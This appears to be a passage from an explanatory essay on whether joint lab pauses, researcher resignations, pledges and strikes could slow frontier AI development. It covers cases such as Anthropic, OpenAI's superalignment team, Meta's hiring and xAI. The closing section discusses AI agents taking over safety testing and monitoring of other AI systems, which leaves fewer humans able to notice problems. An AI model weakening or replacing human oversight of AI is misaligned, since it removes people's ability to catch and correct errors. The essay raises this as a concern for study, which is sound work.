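### Why a joint slowdown is a different question

If one lab leaves, the other leading labs replace it. In a joint slowdown those labs are holding back too, so the replacement has to come from outside the agreement. Suppose that in the worked example all the leading labs stop, and the best lab outside the agreement is nine months behind instead of three. If that lab works independently, the delay is nine months. If it relies on copying, 48-hour tasks arrive after 16.2 months instead of 3.6, a delay of 12.6 months, compared with 6.6 months when only one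 lab stopped. A joint slowdown could have a large effect even if each lab would be fully replaceable by itself, because the joint effect is not the sum of what each lab would achieve alone.

The objection about China also depends on who stops. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is an argument against the whole American industry stopping. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese labs. If all American labs stopped, Chinese labs could eventually overtake them, but if the pause was shorter than the Chinese lag, they would have to speed up to do it. The limits on chip sales would make speeding up harder.

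A joint slowdown has problems that a single lab's pause does not. The fewer labs that continue, the more each of them stands to gain, so each participant is tempted to cheat. Anthropic therefore argues that labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause. If the least cautious developers didn't join, they could use the time to catch up, which Anthropic warns might leave everyone less safe.

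American antitrust law also makes it harder for labs to pause together. A lab can pause by itself with little legal risk, but Felstead explains that courts might treat an agreement between competitors to stop developing products as an illegal restriction of output, without considering its purpose. Felstead discusses a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause work on similar models whenever one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The binding promises and checks needed to make this scheme effective would also make it look like an illegal agreement. A law that required labs to stop would largely avoid the problem.

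Most supporters of the July letter don't want development to stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as controlling when models above a certain capability appear. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works on strategy at OpenAI, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Evidence about one lab stopping completely has little bearing on a slowdown like this, because the labs would keep their staff, chips and customers and continue to compete within a limit.

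If the labs are right that only joint restraint would work, they have good reason to support rules that bind them all. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic has done less to obtain such rules than its own reasoning calls for. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a simpler request from protesters who marched between the two companies' offices in July. They wanted every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. A lab that made this promise would lose nothing if its rivals refused. Anthropic has come close to making it. In June it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which is weaker than a commitment.

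## When a researcher leaves an AI lab

A researcher who resigns leaves the chips, code and unfinished models with the employer, whereas a lab that closes stops using them, at least for a while. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, quit in protest on 8 September 2026. He asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). That phrase is the substitution claim as a lab employee would put it.

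The effect of a resignation depends partly on the researcher's job. Capabilities researchers make models more powerful, while safety researchers work on keeping them under control, so their departures may have opposite effects.

### Capabilities researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive capabilities researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, and that its speed of progress is proportional to the square root of their number. If one leaves and nobody replaces her, progress slows by 0.05%, and after a year the lab is about four hours behind where it would have been. Losing someone who contributes as much as 20 average colleagues would put it almost four days behind. Losing 100 ordinary researchers would put it 19 days behind.

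The square root is a guess, and researchers' contributions vary more in practice than in this example, since one person may have the idea that makes a whole project work. The example still shows why a single resignation can have an effect that nobody outside the lab could detect.

The effect on overall AI progress also depends on where the researcher goes. If she joins a rival, the rival gains roughly what the lab loses, and she may bring useful methods with her. If she leaves AI research, the field has one fewer experienced researcher until someone trains a newcomer, as with the missile engineers.

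### What very high pay shows

In mid-2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their staff. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles had received such offers.

The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta a few months later. These totals are upper limits, because much of the money comes as shares and bonuses that depend on the share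 price and on the researcher staying.

An employer has no reason to pay this much for someone it could replace with an equally good and cheaper candidate, so the offers are good evidence that Meta did not regard leading researchers as interchangeable. But the difference it saw between them may have been tiny. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing power for research. A researcher who costs $62.5 million a year, as Deitke does on the reported figures, is worth hiring if he makes that computing power just over 0.3% more productive than the next candidate would. A lab may therefore pay a researcher a very large sum even when a replacement would do almost as well, if the researcher influences a large enough budget.

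Some of a researcher's pay may have nothing to do with his work. If hiring him is worth $30 million a year to one lab, and keeping him from a rival is worth another $40 million, the lab will pay up to $70 million. Employers also find research talent hard to judge, so an offer from one lab can convince others that a person is exceptional and raise that person's pay further. A famous recruit may also help to attract colleagues or investors.

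Meta's later results suggest that the hires helped, though it was also spending heavily on data centres. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed users in April 2025. A year later it released Muse Spark, which was two to five months behind the leading models, according to a commenter on the May 2026 forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* So a company with enough money and chips was able to nearly catch up, though it did not take the lead.

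The bidding concerned a small number of people, so it is weak evidence about a typical researcher. But pay does make leaving expensive for ordinary staff. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Giving up those shares made his warning more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

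### Safety researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and divided its work among other groups. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

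OpenAI's model development did not visibly slow after the departures, and four months later the company released o1-preview, which led the field. Losing these researchers did more damage to its safety work, since several of them were experienced and no single team was now responsible for it. But some of their research continued at Anthropic, where Leike carried on his work and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined him in August to work on the same problems.

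Publicity around the departures also changed one of OpenAI's policies. Journalists discovered that departing employees risked losing their shares unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from the promise, which made it easier for employees who left later to speak.

Safety researchers may be able to slow a lab down by leaving. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a strike by safety staff alone would have considerable impact because unsolved safety problems hold up new models. OpenAI, for example, held back Astra until it had better safeguards. Losing the people who build safeguards delays a lab's models if the lab keeps to its rules about when a model is safe to release, but if it relaxes those rules when they leave, it may release models sooner and with less testing. A safety researcher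 considering resigning therefore needs to judge how firmly the employer would keep its rules.

### Groups that leave together

A group that leaves can build a competitor, which few individuals can do. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including the lead author of the company's GPT-3 paper, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI still led the field with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the same month Anthropic released its first Claude model.

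Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have finished GPT-4 sooner if Anthropic's founders had stayed. But they kept working on AI after they left, and eventually built a second frontier lab. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI works harder when Anthropic is ahead, the substitution rate for AI progress was probably above 1 in the long run. Anthropic's founders could reply that they wanted to make development safer, and that OpenAI would have faced strong competition from Google anyway. Sutskever also kept working in AI after leaving OpenAI, founding Safe Superintelligence a month later.

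Elon Musk's xAI lost an even larger part of its founding team. He started it in 2023 with 11 co-founders, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026. Estimates that spring put the company three to seven months behind the leaders. This is weak evidence of how much the departures harmed xAI, because it built the models behind those estimates while some of the co-founders were still there. People also tend to leave companies that are already struggling, so the poor results may have caused some of the departures. The company kept its enormous data centres, and the Defense Department was using its Grok models that autumn. xAI survived losing every co-founder, but it had not shown that it could catch up without them.

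### Protest and its effects

Others had left with public warnings before Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had about a million views in two days and that Leike's 2024 post had reached 6.1 million. Coxon's had 169 million by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

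There is no public sign that his departure slowed Anthropic's research. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead but feared competition would force it to.

The response from Coxon's colleagues probably mattered more than the loss of his work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, and all three were still working there. paddo argues that their confirmation, rather than the message itself, explains the post's reach.

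Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in an essay published the day before, Amodei had written that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Politicians responded quickly, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, while the Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, though Sanders had been drafting it before Coxon resigned. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council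 considered a package of AI bills, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Warnings can be replaceable too. Lab employees had already published the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for caution two days before Coxon's post. Lichtenberg attributes much of the reaction to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres that year, and notes that a warning can spread because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true. If Lichtenberg is right, another insider's resignation that autumn might have had a similar effect. But the earlier warnings reached far fewer people, so Coxon could not have counted on someone else's warning to have the same effect.

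### Should worried staff stay?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. If it doesn't, he wants the labs that build the most powerful systems to employ many people who take the danger seriously, and a campaign for such people to quit would remove them. The labs would barely slow down but, as in the missile example, fewer of the remaining staff would object to a dangerous decision.

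Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause may well fail, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He still expects reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out to help on balance, even without a pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) that a careful lab racing to build dangerous AI before its rivals is doing much the same as an openly aggressive one, however good its intentions.

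The disagreement depends largely on how much influence worried employees have while they stay. Hubinger's statement was influential because he still led a team at Anthropic. But he might not have made it that week if Coxon had not resigned.

### Stopping only if others stop

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for people who think that leaving alone would achieve nothing. Each signatory would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab signed too. They could take leave, refuse to work or switch to safety projects. A website would publish the number of signatures from each lab, without naming the labs, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect.

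The pledge removes the risk of stopping alone, but signatories could still lose their jobs. Researchers on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed, and staff at Chinese labs could face worse. The organisers would also have to verify signatories' employment without their employers finding out, a problem the proposal does not fully solve.

The minimum number is hard to choose because a low one would achieve little directly and a high one might never be reached. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, a three-month stoppage by 100 of them would delay the lab by less than five days, whereas one by 900 would delay it by about two months. The proposal argues that even a pledge that is never carried out could influence governments, because promising to make a sacrifice is stronger evidence of concern than signing a letter.

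In November, Abu Baker proposed a strike of two weeks to a month to demand progress towards an international pause. He thinks American labs could stop for that long without losing their lead. A commenter on his post noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was six months behind OpenAI's models on a general index of capabilities.

Some employees are seeking the right to refuse particular work without leaving. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind's 1,200 London staff will soon vote on a union, whose organisers want members to be able to turn down projects such as automated killing or surveillance. Google could still give the work to staff elsewhere, as the Defense Department gave Google's part of Project Maven to other contractors.

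### When AI does more of the research

Axios reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Abu Baker fears that researchers will then lose the power to slow development by striking, and *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* also warns that their opportunity may be closing.

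The case for this view is that a lab can assign more AI agents to a departing employee's project the same day, and the agents' records preserve much of what the employee knew. Suppose automation makes the lab in the earlier example so much less dependent on human researchers that losing 10% of them slows progress by about 1% instead of 5%. A year after those 100 researchers leave, the lab would be less than four days behind instead of 19.

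But the lab may now lose much more progress in those four days. If automation has also made it five times as fast, it loses as much in four days as it used to lose in about 19. Each remaining person may direct hundreds of agents and a large share of the chips, so a bad choice of experiments wastes more than before. People with unusually good judgement could therefore become harder to replace, even as most of their colleagues become easier to replace.

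Agents could take over much of safety researchers' testing and monitoring, but the lab would then rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. If only ten people still understand a lab's research well enough to notice that something is wrong, one resignation removes a tenth of its human oversight, even if the work doesn't slow down.
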